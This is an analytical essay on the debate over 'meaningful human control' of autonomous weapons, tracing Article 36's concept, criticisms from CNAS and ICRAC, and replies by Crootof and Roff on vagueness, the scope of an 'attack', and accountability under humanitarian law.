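# Criticisms of Article 36's "meaningful human control" and the replies to them

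## What Article 36 means by "meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in the international debate over autonomous weapons. The phrase refers to substantial, rather than nominal, human control over individual attacks, which the organisation thinks such weapons put at risk. The organisation is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 provision that requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Campaigners, scholars and some governments soon took up the phrase, but critics call it too vague to guide policy or law. Judging that criticism requires knowing what Article 36 meant by the phrase and what it deliberately left open.

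### Autonomous weapons and the law on attacks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the weapon strikes when its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or some other signal that matches a general "target profile". This does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines are autonomous weapons in this sense, and so are some of the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, but an aircraft that only navigates by itself is not. For the ICRC, the distinguishing feature of these weapons is that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object or person will trigger a strike, or exactly when and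 where it will happen.

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, has three main rules for attacks. The rule of distinction allows forces to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm it may cause would be excessive compared with the military gain the attacker expects. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, such as verifying the target beforehand and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Additional Protocol I defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, but does not specify its size or duration.

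The main diplomatic forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states restrict certain kinds of weapons. According to Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the CCW discussions began in 2014, and its Group of Governmental Experts has led them since 2017. The mandate published by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, requires the group to adopt its report by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text.

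### A British pledge and three requirements

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the pledge but doubted that government policy matched it. Two years earlier, in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the Ministry of Defence had described a hypothetical aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be "entirely legal" provided that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and satisfied the rules of engagement.

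Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the April paper that introduced the phrase, sets the pledge against the doctrine note. Nobody envisages a weapon that operates without a person setting at least some parameters of its mission. If that much counts as human control, a promise of human control excludes very little. So Article 36 asked the government to commit itself to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and gave three requirements:

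- **Information.** The operator, and others who plan the attack, need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why a given object has come up as a target, of the mission's objectives, and of the immediate and longer-term effects the weapon will have in that place.
- **Action.** A human operator has to start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for its outcome.

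Article 36 added that the list might be incomplete. It wanted states to write the requirement into international law, along with a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with the term "meaningful human control". The shorter phrase "human control" was already in use, including in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive.

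By November 2013 Article 36 was asking governments "what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?" The question appears in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), its memo to CCW delegates. Article 36 wanted states to begin their answers with weapons they already owned, and its main example was the sensor-fused weapon. A commander fires such a weapon, for instance an artillery shell, over a chosen area. Its sensors then search for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches, which might be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. The commander has no control over the weapon after launch.

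Article 36 located human control in the programming of the target profile and in the limits on the area and time in which the weapon searches. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander can be expected to know what else the weapon might hit there. In a revised memo of May 2014, Article 36 added the Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that users can program to begin searching only at a given point or to accept targets only inside a designated box. Even so, the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to monitor the engagement until impact.

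### The two premises

*Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper prepared in April 2016 for a CCW meeting, is Article 36's fullest statement of the concept. Richard Moyes, the organisation's managing partner, wrote it, drawing on joint work with Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University. The paper derives the requirement for meaningful human control from two premises.

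1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
2. A person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts, with no clear understanding of what is going on, does not exercise human control in a substantive sense.

The fire-button example comes from the November 2013 memo, in which a person presses the button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Military writers would describe that person as "in the loop", meaning that the weapon does not fire without them. Article 36 argues that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control.

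Together, the premises imply that there must be some human control and that it must be more than nominal. Article 36 uses "meaningful" to describe that threshold. The premises do not specify where the threshold lies, which Article 36 presents as a matter for states to discuss and negotiate.

### Why "over individual attacks"

Many people who borrowed Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" left out the last three words. As UNIDIR pointed out in 2014, the short version leaves it unclear whether people must control the weapon, its critical functions (such as selecting and attacking targets) or each attack. Article 36 specified individual attacks for a legal reason.

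Article 36 starts from the view that the law of war addresses human beings. A weapon programmed to fire at heat patterns common to armoured vehicles carries out a process whose results a commander anticipated when judging the planned attack lawful. It does not itself apply the rule of distinction. Additional Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Article 36 takes this to mean people, who must judge a specific military objective in the circumstances of the time. On this reading, each attack needs its own human legal judgement. A machine may therefore not proceed from one attack to the next without one, and it may not set its own military objective. Article 36 stresses that the argument does not depend on how capable the machine is, since better sensors would not change whom the law addresses.

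Article 36's concept of meaningful human control allows one human decision to cover several shots. The organisation accepted from the start that an individual attack may include several target objects, and in 2016 it wrote of multiple strikes within one attack. But it insists that an attack have some boundary in space, time or concept. Without one, a commander could approve a large operation on its expected overall results, even though it contained strikes that would be violations if judged individually.

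Military planners distinguish the tactical level (the local fight) from the operational level (the campaign) and the strategic level (the war as a whole). In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a companion paper for the same CCW meeting, Roff and Moyes (2016) place the required control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgement, so an order from a general who directs the campaign would not be enough.

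Article 36 fears that autonomy will stretch the concept of "an attack" until it involves too little human judgement to protect anyone. Users of a weapon that can search a wide region for days may be tempted to call the whole deployment one attack and make a single legal judgement for all of it. Article 36 intends the requirement of meaningful control to counter this. States and lawyers disagree about where one attack ends. The ICRC acknowledges the disagreement and takes a narrower view than Article 36, treating each selection and engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the system.

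### The four key elements

In 2016, Article 36 replaced its three requirements from 2013 with four "key elements". It kept information and accountability, broadened action to include judgement and the possibility of intervention, and added the technology itself.

**Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** A predictable weapon responds in ways its users can expect. A reliable one is not prone to failure, and when it does fail, it avoids the outcomes its designers most wanted to prevent. Transparency means that practical users can understand how the weapon works. Roff and Moyes also ask that an operator be able, if necessary, to query the system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions, and that designers have a practical user in mind, not an ideal one in a laboratory. A weapon can have all these qualities and still not be under meaningful human control, because control also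 depends on where and how people use it.

The people who plan and decide on an attack need **accurate information**. They have to know the outcome they seek, including the consequences they want to avoid. They have to understand which objects fit the weapon's target profile, including any the commander doesn't mean to hit, and how the weapon applies force. A heavy explosive with a wide blast calls for a different judgement from a narrow projectile that throws no fragments. They also have to know the context, above all whether civilians are present. For the sensor-fused shell, this would mean knowing what heat signature sets it off, how far its effects reach, and whether a school bus is likely to cross the search area.

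Article 36's most definite claim is about predictability, which it argues depends partly on the weapon but more fundamentally on how the weapon interacts with the place where it operates. In any given environment, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation make it harder for the commander to foresee what will happen, and so reduce human control. Time matters because people and objects move in and out of the area unpredictably, and because the commander's intentions may change after launch.

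The claim holds only when the environments being compared are equally complex. A commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a much smaller piece of land, so no single limit in square kilometres or hours would suit every weapon, and Article 36 proposes none. It also does not expect certainty, since commanders already accept some doubt about the effects of the weapons they use.

Article 36 calls for timely judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention. Someone has to weigh the information and choose to activate the weapon while that information, such as who is in a street, is still accurate. If something went wrong, an investigator would probably start with this decision, even if the cause turned out to be a faulty part or a bad intelligence report. For a weapon that operates over a longer period, Article 36 adds that some means of stopping it "may be necessary",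 which is weaker than demanding a human override on every weapon at every moment. Roff and Moyes want some feature for timely intervention even in systems that work faster than people can, but they allow another system or process to intervene. For them, "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it might do.

Article 36's accountability framework covers the commander, who must answer for the specific attack they are responsible for, and the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon and supplies the information. Roff and Moyes say that accountability places responsibility on human beings after an attack, and that the prospect of consequences shapes how people behave beforehand. Some writers fear an "accountability gap", in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and no person can be held responsible. Roff and Moyes expect this problem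 to become more manageable once states accept the requirement of control, because the people who exercise control will then answer for the result.

### What the 2016 paper leaves open

All four elements come in degrees. A commander can know more or less about a target area, and a weapon can be more or less reliable. Article 36 treats the elements as cumulative and concludes that each needs a test of "sufficiency", but does not supply the tests.

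Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. If the group is in a reasonably bounded area that the commander knows about, one legal judgement for the whole group might be reasonable. If the same vehicles are spread over a wider area that the commander knows less about, that judgement at some point stops being reasonable, and Article 36 does not say where that point is. The legal uncertainty is about what may count as "a specific military objective" and as "an attack", and Article 36 holds that existing law alone does not resolve it.

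Roff and Moyes raise other unsettled questions, including how far engineers can program human control into a machine in advance, and how far present military practice, which already has limits, should set the standard for the future. They expect the final line to be a political choice, with actors preferring different answers according to their interests.

The definition Article 36 proposed to the CCW was open in the same way. It defined lethal autonomous weapons systems as weapons "operating with elements of autonomy and without the necessary forms of human control". States would have to agree which forms of control are necessary before anyone could say which weapons the definition covers, and Article 36 wanted them to make that question the main focus of their work.

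## The 2015 CNAS primer and Article 36's reply

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a detailed criticism of Article 36's phrase in March 2015, a month before states held their second CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the CNAS fellow Paul Scharre agreed that some human control over weapons is essential but objected that nobody had settled what "meaningful" requires.

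Horowitz and Scharre wrote that without a clear definition, the phrase "risks being only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". At best, it shifts the argument from autonomous weapons to what "meaningful" means. It could also make the problem look solved while the governments repeating the phrase mean different things by it. At worst, an undefined term that took hold in international discussions could lead to flawed policy. They don't say what such a policy would be, but their main example suggests a definition so strict that it forbids weapons armies already use, including some that make civilian casualties less likely.

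### ICRAC's conditions and the catapult

That example came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics. In May 2014 ICRAC gave CCW delegates three "minimum necessary standards" for meaningful human control:

- A commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area and its context, and must be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning of the attack.
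- That person must take an active mental part in the attack. They need enough time to think about what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm might follow.
- There must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Two months later, Scharre wrote in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* that these standards, if adopted and read strictly, would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. The primer turns his objection into a general test, arguing that a definition is impractical, and that states are unlikely to adopt it, if it rules out weapons already used without controversy. Horowitz and Scharre add that such a definition would miss its purpose, since campaigners worry mainly about future weapons, and a standard that most old weapons fail cannot show what is new about autonomy.

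The catapult fails two of ICRAC's conditions because its crew lacks full, current knowledge of the area where the stone will land and cannot stop the stone after launch.

Horowitz and Scharre hold that a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, knows the target only through sensors and computers, and relies on a computer to guide the missile, which leaves little room for the deliberation that ICRAC wants. They say the pilot still has control because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the wider situation and judges whether the shot is lawful, which the person in Article 36's fire-button example does not do.

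According to the primer, at least 30 countries have automatic systems that defend ships, vehicles and bases against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and watch it so that they can switch it off. They do not approve each shot, because the attack may come too fast. Such a system can meet ICRAC's demand for a means to abort, but it does not meet the demand for time to think about each target.

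This seems right as a criticism of ICRAC's wording. Hardly any commander has ever had "full" awareness, so it is odd to call it a minimum. But the test relies heavily on the idea that long use without controversy shows adequate control, and there are reasons to doubt that. Horowitz and Scharre say the defensive systems have raised no significant questions about their legality or appropriateness in decades of use. Yet their own real-world example of an accountability gap is the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war and killed the crews.

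Landmines, which are also autonomous weapons, are another problem for the primer's test. According to the ICRC, states restricted them by treaty in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996, and in 1997 an overwhelming majority chose to ban anti-personnel mines. Armies had long used mines by then, so past acceptance is a poor guide to what states will accept later. The test is better for predicting what governments will sign today than for measuring how much control is enough.

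ICRAC's members responded to the difficulty in different ways. Sharkey (2018), writing as the group's chair, restated the conditions in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He required full awareness at the moment when someone initiates a specific attack, which is a little easier to satisfy, but he kept the word "full" and the requirement for a means to abort. He argued from psychology that people under time pressure fall back on fast, automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt and makes them likely to accept whatever a computer suggests. He cited an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. Sharkey therefore rejected any arrangement in which a program picks the target and a person has a short time to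 veto it, so his version still conflicts with many of the defensive systems on the CNAS list. His evidence also suggests that the pilot with seconds to decide may have less control than Horowitz and Scharre assume.

A year later two other ICRAC members gave ground. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, conceded that a single strict formula for every weapon and every use can be "overly restrictive". Their proposal has a default and a set of exceptions. By default, a person selects the target, or chooses among targets that a program suggests. States could then agree on exceptions according to the weapon's mission, the place of use and the way the weapon works:

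- For targets that planners have already identified and located, a person may simply approve the program's selection.
- For the defence of sites or vehicles with people in them, a person may supervise and keep a veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini name the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS.
- Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, always count in favour of stricter control.

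Article 36 allows no exception for a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation. This answers most of the CNAS objection. The catapult passes because its crew picks the target, and the defensive systems pass too. The sensor-fused shell apparently fails because it finds its own target after launch, although armies already own such shells.

### The primer's own definition

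None of this directly counts against Article 36, which in 2013 had asked only for "adequate" information. Horowitz and Scharre themselves find "adequate" more suitable than ICRAC's standard. They take it to mean enough information about the target, the weapon and the context for a person to make an informed decision about whether their own action is lawful. No one person has to know everything. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may rely on the lawyers, staff and commanders who approved it, and each of them is responsible for their own part.

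From their survey of present practice they draw three components of meaningful human control:

1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it effectively.

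The list does not require anyone to be able to recall a weapon after launch. A "fire and forget" missile can meet its requirements, provided its users understand how the missile behaves and where it fails.

"Informed", "enough" and "effectively" are also open to interpretation, so the components partly shift the dispute to what those words mean. The primer still makes some progress, because it specifies that a person needs enough information to judge lawfulness under the existing law of war. But if meaningful control is whatever lets a person comply with the law, it is hard to see what the phrase adds to the law.

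Horowitz and Scharre leave that question open, along with two others. The first is which level of command must exercise control. When soldiers storm a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier decides in a fraction of a second whether to shoot. All of these decisions are meaningful. Horowitz and Scharre note Article 36's answer, that control belongs at the level of the individual attack, and ask why. The second is whether meaningful human control is the right concept at all. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), delivered in Geneva that April, presented the three components as findings about today's weapons and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

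More than a decade later, writers still disagree about what "meaningful human control" means. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the phrase still has no universally accepted definition and no place in existing humanitarian law. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command", partly to ease the tension between the benefits of autonomy and the reluctance to give up human control. It treats control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Article 36 asks for less, saying only that longer operations may need some means of stopping the weapon. ICRAC uses the phrase more strictly than Article 36 does, and CNAS uses it more loosely, so a missile that nobody can recall is under meaningful human control on some of these accounts and not on others. This disagreement is fairly good evidence for the charge that the phrase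 is a catchphrase.

### Would another adjective do better?

Article 36 had never insisted on the word "meaningful". Its memo of May 2014 lists "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as alternatives for the same or similar concepts, and Horowitz and Scharre quote the list. At the April 2015 meeting, where CNAS also spoke, Article 36 responded to the complaint that the concept was vague, without naming anyone who had made it. It told delegates that no state had argued for weapons without human control, or with control "devoid of meaning". In its statements, collected in *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), it invited states to press for focused work on the concept if they found it too vague.

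Article 36 made its fuller argument in its background paper of April 2016. That paper also names no critic, so it is a reply to a type of objection and not to the primer in particular. Article 36 wrote that critics "fixate" on "meaningful" and miss the point. It argued that with "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary", states would still have to decide which elements of human control they require, and each word would stay vague until they did. Article 36 also speculated that some of the criticism reflects states' discomfort with language they did not initiate. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the criticism is correct, and it would hardly explain an objection from a think tank.

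Article 36 still preferred "meaningful" because the word is broad and general, whereas "appropriate" depends on the context. The word also comes from an overarching principle, whereas "effective" and "sufficient" point to an outcome, and it suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) added that "meaningful" arguably brings in concerns about human dignity, while "sufficient" sounds like a bare minimum. These reasons concern tone and emphasis, and would not help a military lawyer decide whether a particular weapon meets the standard.

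The argument that other terms are just as vague works against opponents who favor one of those terms. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a government that defends that wording can't easily reject "meaningful" for being undefined. The argument doesn't work against Horowitz and Scharre, who never proposed a better adjective but wanted a definition, and who could make the same complaint about "appropriate". If the terms are equally vague, that is a reason not to argue over which one to use, but whichever is used still needs a definition.

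Article 36's stronger reply is that the phrase is deliberately empty. In 2016 it called meaningful human control "a space for discussion and negotiation", and in 2017 a "placeholder". On this view, the phrase establishes that some human control is necessary, and states work out how much. Horowitz and Scharre partly agree, accepting that discussing the phrase could be a starting point. The two sides mainly disagree about the order of work. In its 2014 memo, Article 36 wanted states to accept the principle before they worked through the details. Horowitz and Scharre feared what would happen if the term became established in diplomacy before anyone had defined it.

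If states accept the principle before defining it, they may all endorse the phrase but continue to mean different things by it. If they wait for a definition, a state that wants no new rule can dispute the definition indefinitely in a forum that decides by consensus. Article 36's choice to put the principle first makes sense for an organisation that was trying to get negotiations started, but it works only if states then define the principle.

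Article 36 presented the concept as one that people with different expectations of autonomous weapons could all discuss, but that discussion may be less open than it sounds. Article 36 told the 2015 meeting that whether someone finds the concept useful probably depends on whether they want to develop fully autonomous weapons, and that it expected focused discussion to end in a prohibition. An advocate is entitled to a preferred outcome, but a government that wants to keep such weapons available has reason to treat the undefined word "meaningful" as a first step toward a ban, and to ask what it means before agreeing to it.

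### When one attack grows too large

In the primer, Horowitz and Scharre also ask what the phrase adds to existing law, and they describe two schools of thought. One sees meaningful human control as a design principle that helps armies comply with existing law. The other, which they call maximalist, sees it as a new legal requirement on a par with distinction and proportionality, so a weapon that lacked it would be illegal even if it broke no other rule. They press the maximalists to say what problem remains if an autonomous weapon can satisfy all the existing rules.

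Article 36 doesn't fit neatly into either school, because it holds both that the law already presupposes a human judgement about each attack and that the law alone can't protect that presupposition. It argues that autonomy could stretch what counts as one attack. At the 2015 meeting, the organisation said that a user has less control when a system operates for longer or over a wider area, when the target description is broader, and when more people and objects in the surroundings match it.

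Article 36's example of the fighting vehicles gives no figures, so the ones used here are invented. Suppose twelve armoured vehicles stand in a fenced depot. The commander has recent images, knows that no civilians are inside, and sends a weapon that will strike each vehicle it detects. One legal judgement can reasonably cover all twelve strikes, because the commander knows what is around every target.

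If the same vehicles disperse across a valley with two villages, the commander still knows their number and type but no longer knows what stands next to each one. If one of them parks beside a clinic, the civilian harm from that strike might be excessive even if the strikes on the other eleven are lawful. A commander who treats the whole operation as one attack would weigh the total expected harm against the gain from destroying all twelve vehicles, and would not weigh the harm at the clinic separately. If the vehicles then scatter across a province and the weapon searches for three days, the judgement rests on little more than averages. The weapon is the same in each case, but the commander makes the legal assessment with less and less information.

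Article 36 also concludes that if autonomous weapons loosen the meaning of "attack", they loosen the standard applied to them in national weapons reviews, which are carried out under the treaty provision the group is named after. This conclusion counters some states' argument that such reviews are enough to deal with autonomy.

On the ICRC's reading, each engagement is a separate attack, so the example mostly does not reveal a gap in the law. The user must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period. Spreading the vehicles out therefore makes the commander's task harder without weakening the requirement. The ICRC also discusses a very similar case, in which a commander activates a weapon against military vehicles without knowing whether other objects in the area could trigger it. It considers that attack indiscriminate and therefore already unlawful.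 On this reading, the commander in the valley must find out more, narrow the search or refrain from attacking. The existing rule is hard to apply because nobody can say exactly when the valley becomes too large.

Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, read the law differently and have formally taken the view that military advantage means the advantage from an attack "as a whole". The US military's law of war manual takes a similar line. The ICRC answers that such a whole must still be finite and that the strikes must belong together, as when loitering weapons hit radars as part of an assault on one air-defence system. Even so, one lawyer might call twelve vehicles from the same unit a single objective when they are scattered over a province, and another might see twelve objectives. The example therefore shows a disagreement about a word on which the main rules depend, rather than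 a gap in the law. That disagreement may be enough for Article 36's purposes, because a commander can choose the wider reading. The ICRC concludes that existing law does not provide all the answers and that states need new rules.

However, Article 36's remedy asks for meaningful human control over individual *attacks*, and Article 36 itself expects autonomy to stretch the meaning of "attack". If a three-day search of a province counts as one attack, then one decision at the start might count as control over an individual attack. Only the requirement that control be "meaningful" could rule this out, and states have yet to define that word. Article 36's reply about the law therefore depends on its reply about vagueness, because the phrase can't prevent this stretching until it has some definite content.

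The organisation did move toward supplying some. In its 2017 paper, Article 36 turned the four key elements into questions for weapons reviewers, such as which civilian objects might match a weapon's target profile, whether a commander can limit the area and time of its operation, and whether anyone can deactivate it after launch. Article 36 suggested that a weapon with a broad target profile might need a smaller area and a shorter time than one with a narrow profile. It acknowledged that these questions draw no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. *Target profiles* (2020) proposed that states make rules about the profiles, together with obligations on how people use the systems. In the valley, such rules could limit what a weapon may treat as an armoured vehicle, regardless of where states decide that one attack ends and the next begins.

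## Rebecca Crootof and Heather Roff on vagueness, law and control

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, then at Yale Law School, partly defends Article 36's choice to put the principle before the definition. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she agrees with the critics that nobody has settled what the phrase requires, but she thinks this may be an advantage. But she worries that states might read the phrase in a way that leaves soldiers and civilians less safe.

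### Three states and one phrase

Crootof imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. State X takes it to mean that an informed person approves each action of the weapon. State Y requires only that an operator oversee the weapon and be able to veto its actions. State Z thinks the original programming is control enough, so nobody needs to watch the weapon. A weapon that searches for radar stations for hours with no link to an operator would be acceptable only to State Z, yet all three could sign the same declaration. Crootof cites an observer's report that an American delegate at the 2014 CCW meeting implied something like State Z's view by reasoning that people control these weapons because they are responsible for programming them.

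A trained and informed person who approves everything the weapon does clearly has meaningful control. The person in Article 36's fire-button example clearly lacks it and, Crootof adds, will probably take the blame if something goes wrong. Her main example of a hard case in between is cyber conflict, where defences may have to react faster than any person can. She thinks requiring human approval of every action there would be dangerous, and asks whether cyberspace needs a different standard from other kinds of warfare.

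Crootof accepts that more detailed definitions, such as the CNAS components, shift the dispute to the wording of those definitions. She still considers this productive, with some reason, since two governments that disagree about "proper training" can at least compare their training courses.

### How vagueness can help

International law depends on the consent of states, and Crootof points out that states often find it easier to accept a general principle first and work out its content later. They agree, for example, that everyone has a right to life, but disagree about abortion and capital punishment. A loose term also suits new technology, because it can rule out extreme cases now and leave room for weapons nobody has foreseen.

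Her closest parallels are two existing restrictions on weapons. One forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning no one can use them in a way that separates lawful targets from unlawful ones. The other forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Both are clear in extreme cases but leave room for good-faith disagreement about the cases in between. When campaigners argued that the law already prohibited anti-personnel landmines as indiscriminate, the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful as such.

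Crootof suggests that a ban on weapons incapable of meaningful human control could join these two restrictions. States would test weapons against the ban in their national reviews, and their practice would gradually make it more concrete. Article 36 observed in 2017 that diplomats had sometimes treated a new obligation and national reviews as opposing approaches, whereas Crootof's proposal would combine them.

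These parallels support only part of her argument. Both restrictions are already binding, so a state that wants to keep a doubtful weapon has to explain why it is lawful. Meaningful human control is not binding, so a government can repeat the phrase without having to defend any weapon against it. The general rule also did not settle the dispute over mines, since most states still needed the separate ban of 1997.

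A more pessimistic article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that states' insistence on using this phrase to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones is a major reason why more than a dozen years of CCW talks have produced no common rules. The article also blames the general dysfunction of multilateral diplomacy, and it's hard to tell how much each cause contributed. A precise phrase might also have failed, because the CCW works by consensus.

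### The interpretive floor

Crootof limits the vagueness with what she calls an interpretive floor. States may read "meaningful human control" in different ways, but no reading may conflict with distinction, proportionality and precautions or take priority over them. Usually there is no conflict, because an operator with more control is better able to take precautions. She sees a danger in definitions, such as ICRAC's, that require control even where it makes an attack more harmful. She repeats the CNAS objection to ICRAC's definition and adds that the definition could endanger troops who rely on automatic defences, since these may engage an incoming threat before anyone knows it is there.

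She illustrates the floor with a commander who must choose between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a human pilot. Suppose the target is an ammunition store beside a row of houses (the details and figures here are invented). The bomber's crew can look at the site as they approach and turn back if they see people in the street. But their bombs are inaccurate, so they need several, and the planners expect eight civilian deaths. The guided munition comes from far away and nobody can recall it, but a single munition is enough, and the planners expect one civilian death.

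Ranking these options by human control would favour the bomber, but the rule on precautions favours the munition because it requires the attacker to minimise civilian harm. The munition also keeps the attacker's crew out of danger. Crootof concludes that states must reject any definition that prioritises human control when doing so increases the risk to soldiers and civilians. She adds that autonomous weapons may offer further gains in distance and accuracy, which an overly strict definition would sacrifice.

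The comparison is convincing as a warning to treaty drafters, but less so as a claim that strict control would contradict existing law. A commander has to take feasible precautions with the weapons the law allows. If a treaty removed the guided munition, the commander could still meet that duty by using the bomber more cautiously or calling off the attack. Any ban on a weapon may rule out some attack in which that weapon would have done less harm than the alternatives.

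The inference from guided munitions to autonomous weapons is also doubtful. In the example, people have chosen the ammunition store as the target, and the munition only has to reach it. An autonomous weapon finds its own target, and its precision in hitting what it detects does not measure how often it detects the wrong thing.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to Article 36, because the guided munition could meet its looser conditions. But in a footnote, Crootof places the group close to State X, quoting a 2014 speech in which Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, said that meaningful human control "can be seen to require deliberative moral reasoning" over individual attacks. This resembles ICRAC's demand for time to deliberate, but it doesn't require approval of each action, since Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes.

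Crootof's floor and Article 36's position would still lead to different conclusions in one kind of case. Suppose good evidence showed that an autonomous weapon searching a very large area would kill fewer civilians than any other available weapon. Article 36 would object if the area were too large for a commander to make a specific legal judgement, because it fears that accepting such attacks would erode the law that protects civilians in later ones. Under Crootof's floor, the fewer civilian deaths would be a reason against the prohibition. Crootof and Article 36 disagree about whether to judge a rule by the expected harm in the attack at hand or by its long-term effect on the law, and neither offers evidence about the size of that effect.

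### Control without criminal liability

Campaigners often say that requiring human control would also solve the accountability problem. Human Rights Watch (2016), which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, expects such a requirement to "promote accountability for unlawful acts". Crootof disagrees. She describes an operator who has enough information and training and decides to deploy a well-tested, largely predictable weapon. Because the weapon can act independently, it does something unexpected that amounts to a serious violation of the law of war.

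On Crootof's account, international criminal law punishes only wilful conduct, and no operator, commander, programmer or manufacturer acted wilfully. So even though everyone can identify the person who was supposedly in control, the accountability gap remains unless states change the criminal standard. She prefers to address it through "war torts", a system of international liability that would compensate victims, improve the formal recognition of state fault and deter serious violations.

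Roff and Moyes gave a partial answer in their joint paper of the same year. They treat the weapon as a tool and hold its user responsible, and they suggest that states could refine this responsibility through existing notions such as recklessness, dereliction of duty or strict liability (liability without fault). Roff had compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. On this analogy, an operator who failed to train and care for the animal could be guilty of dereliction of duty.

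But Crootof's operator has not neglected anything, so only strict liability would apply. Roff and Moyes also note that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness in hostilities. So their answer depends on a change in the law, as Crootof says it must.

Article 36 could reply that accountability is one of its four elements, so an operator whom nobody can hold to account never had meaningful control. This makes its definition consistent, but states would still have to close the accountability gap to meet it. Crootof's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that adopting the phrase is enough to close the gap. It is weaker as an argument against human control, because a pilot who makes an honest mistake with an ordinary missile doesn't act wilfully either.

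### Roff on processes and rules

Heather Roff spoke for ICRAC (2014) at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons and began working with Moyes on his concept of meaningful human control that year. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she writes that academics, politicians and campaigners have fundamentally misunderstood the concept. In her account, it means a set of processes and rules that people create and govern, and has never meant direct physical control over a weapon.

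Roff points out that no weapon in history has been under absolute physical control, since nobody controls a sling stone, an arrow or a nuclear weapon after release. But people do control how an army designs weapons, trains its members and authorises the use of force. American doctrine distinguishes positive control, the assurance that forces carry out authorised orders, from negative control, the prevention of unauthorised use. Roff thinks the underlying dispute is about which tasks a person with authority may delegate, and that diplomats miss this when they argue about whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop".

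Like Crootof, Roff warns that requiring a human to pull the trigger can lead to worse outcomes, such as using an unguided mortar instead of a more accurate system. But she rejects the argument that autonomous weapons are acceptable because they will be as precise as guided munitions. She does so because precision and autonomy are different properties, and an unguided bomb could also behave autonomously. Her objection weakens the last step of Crootof's comparison.

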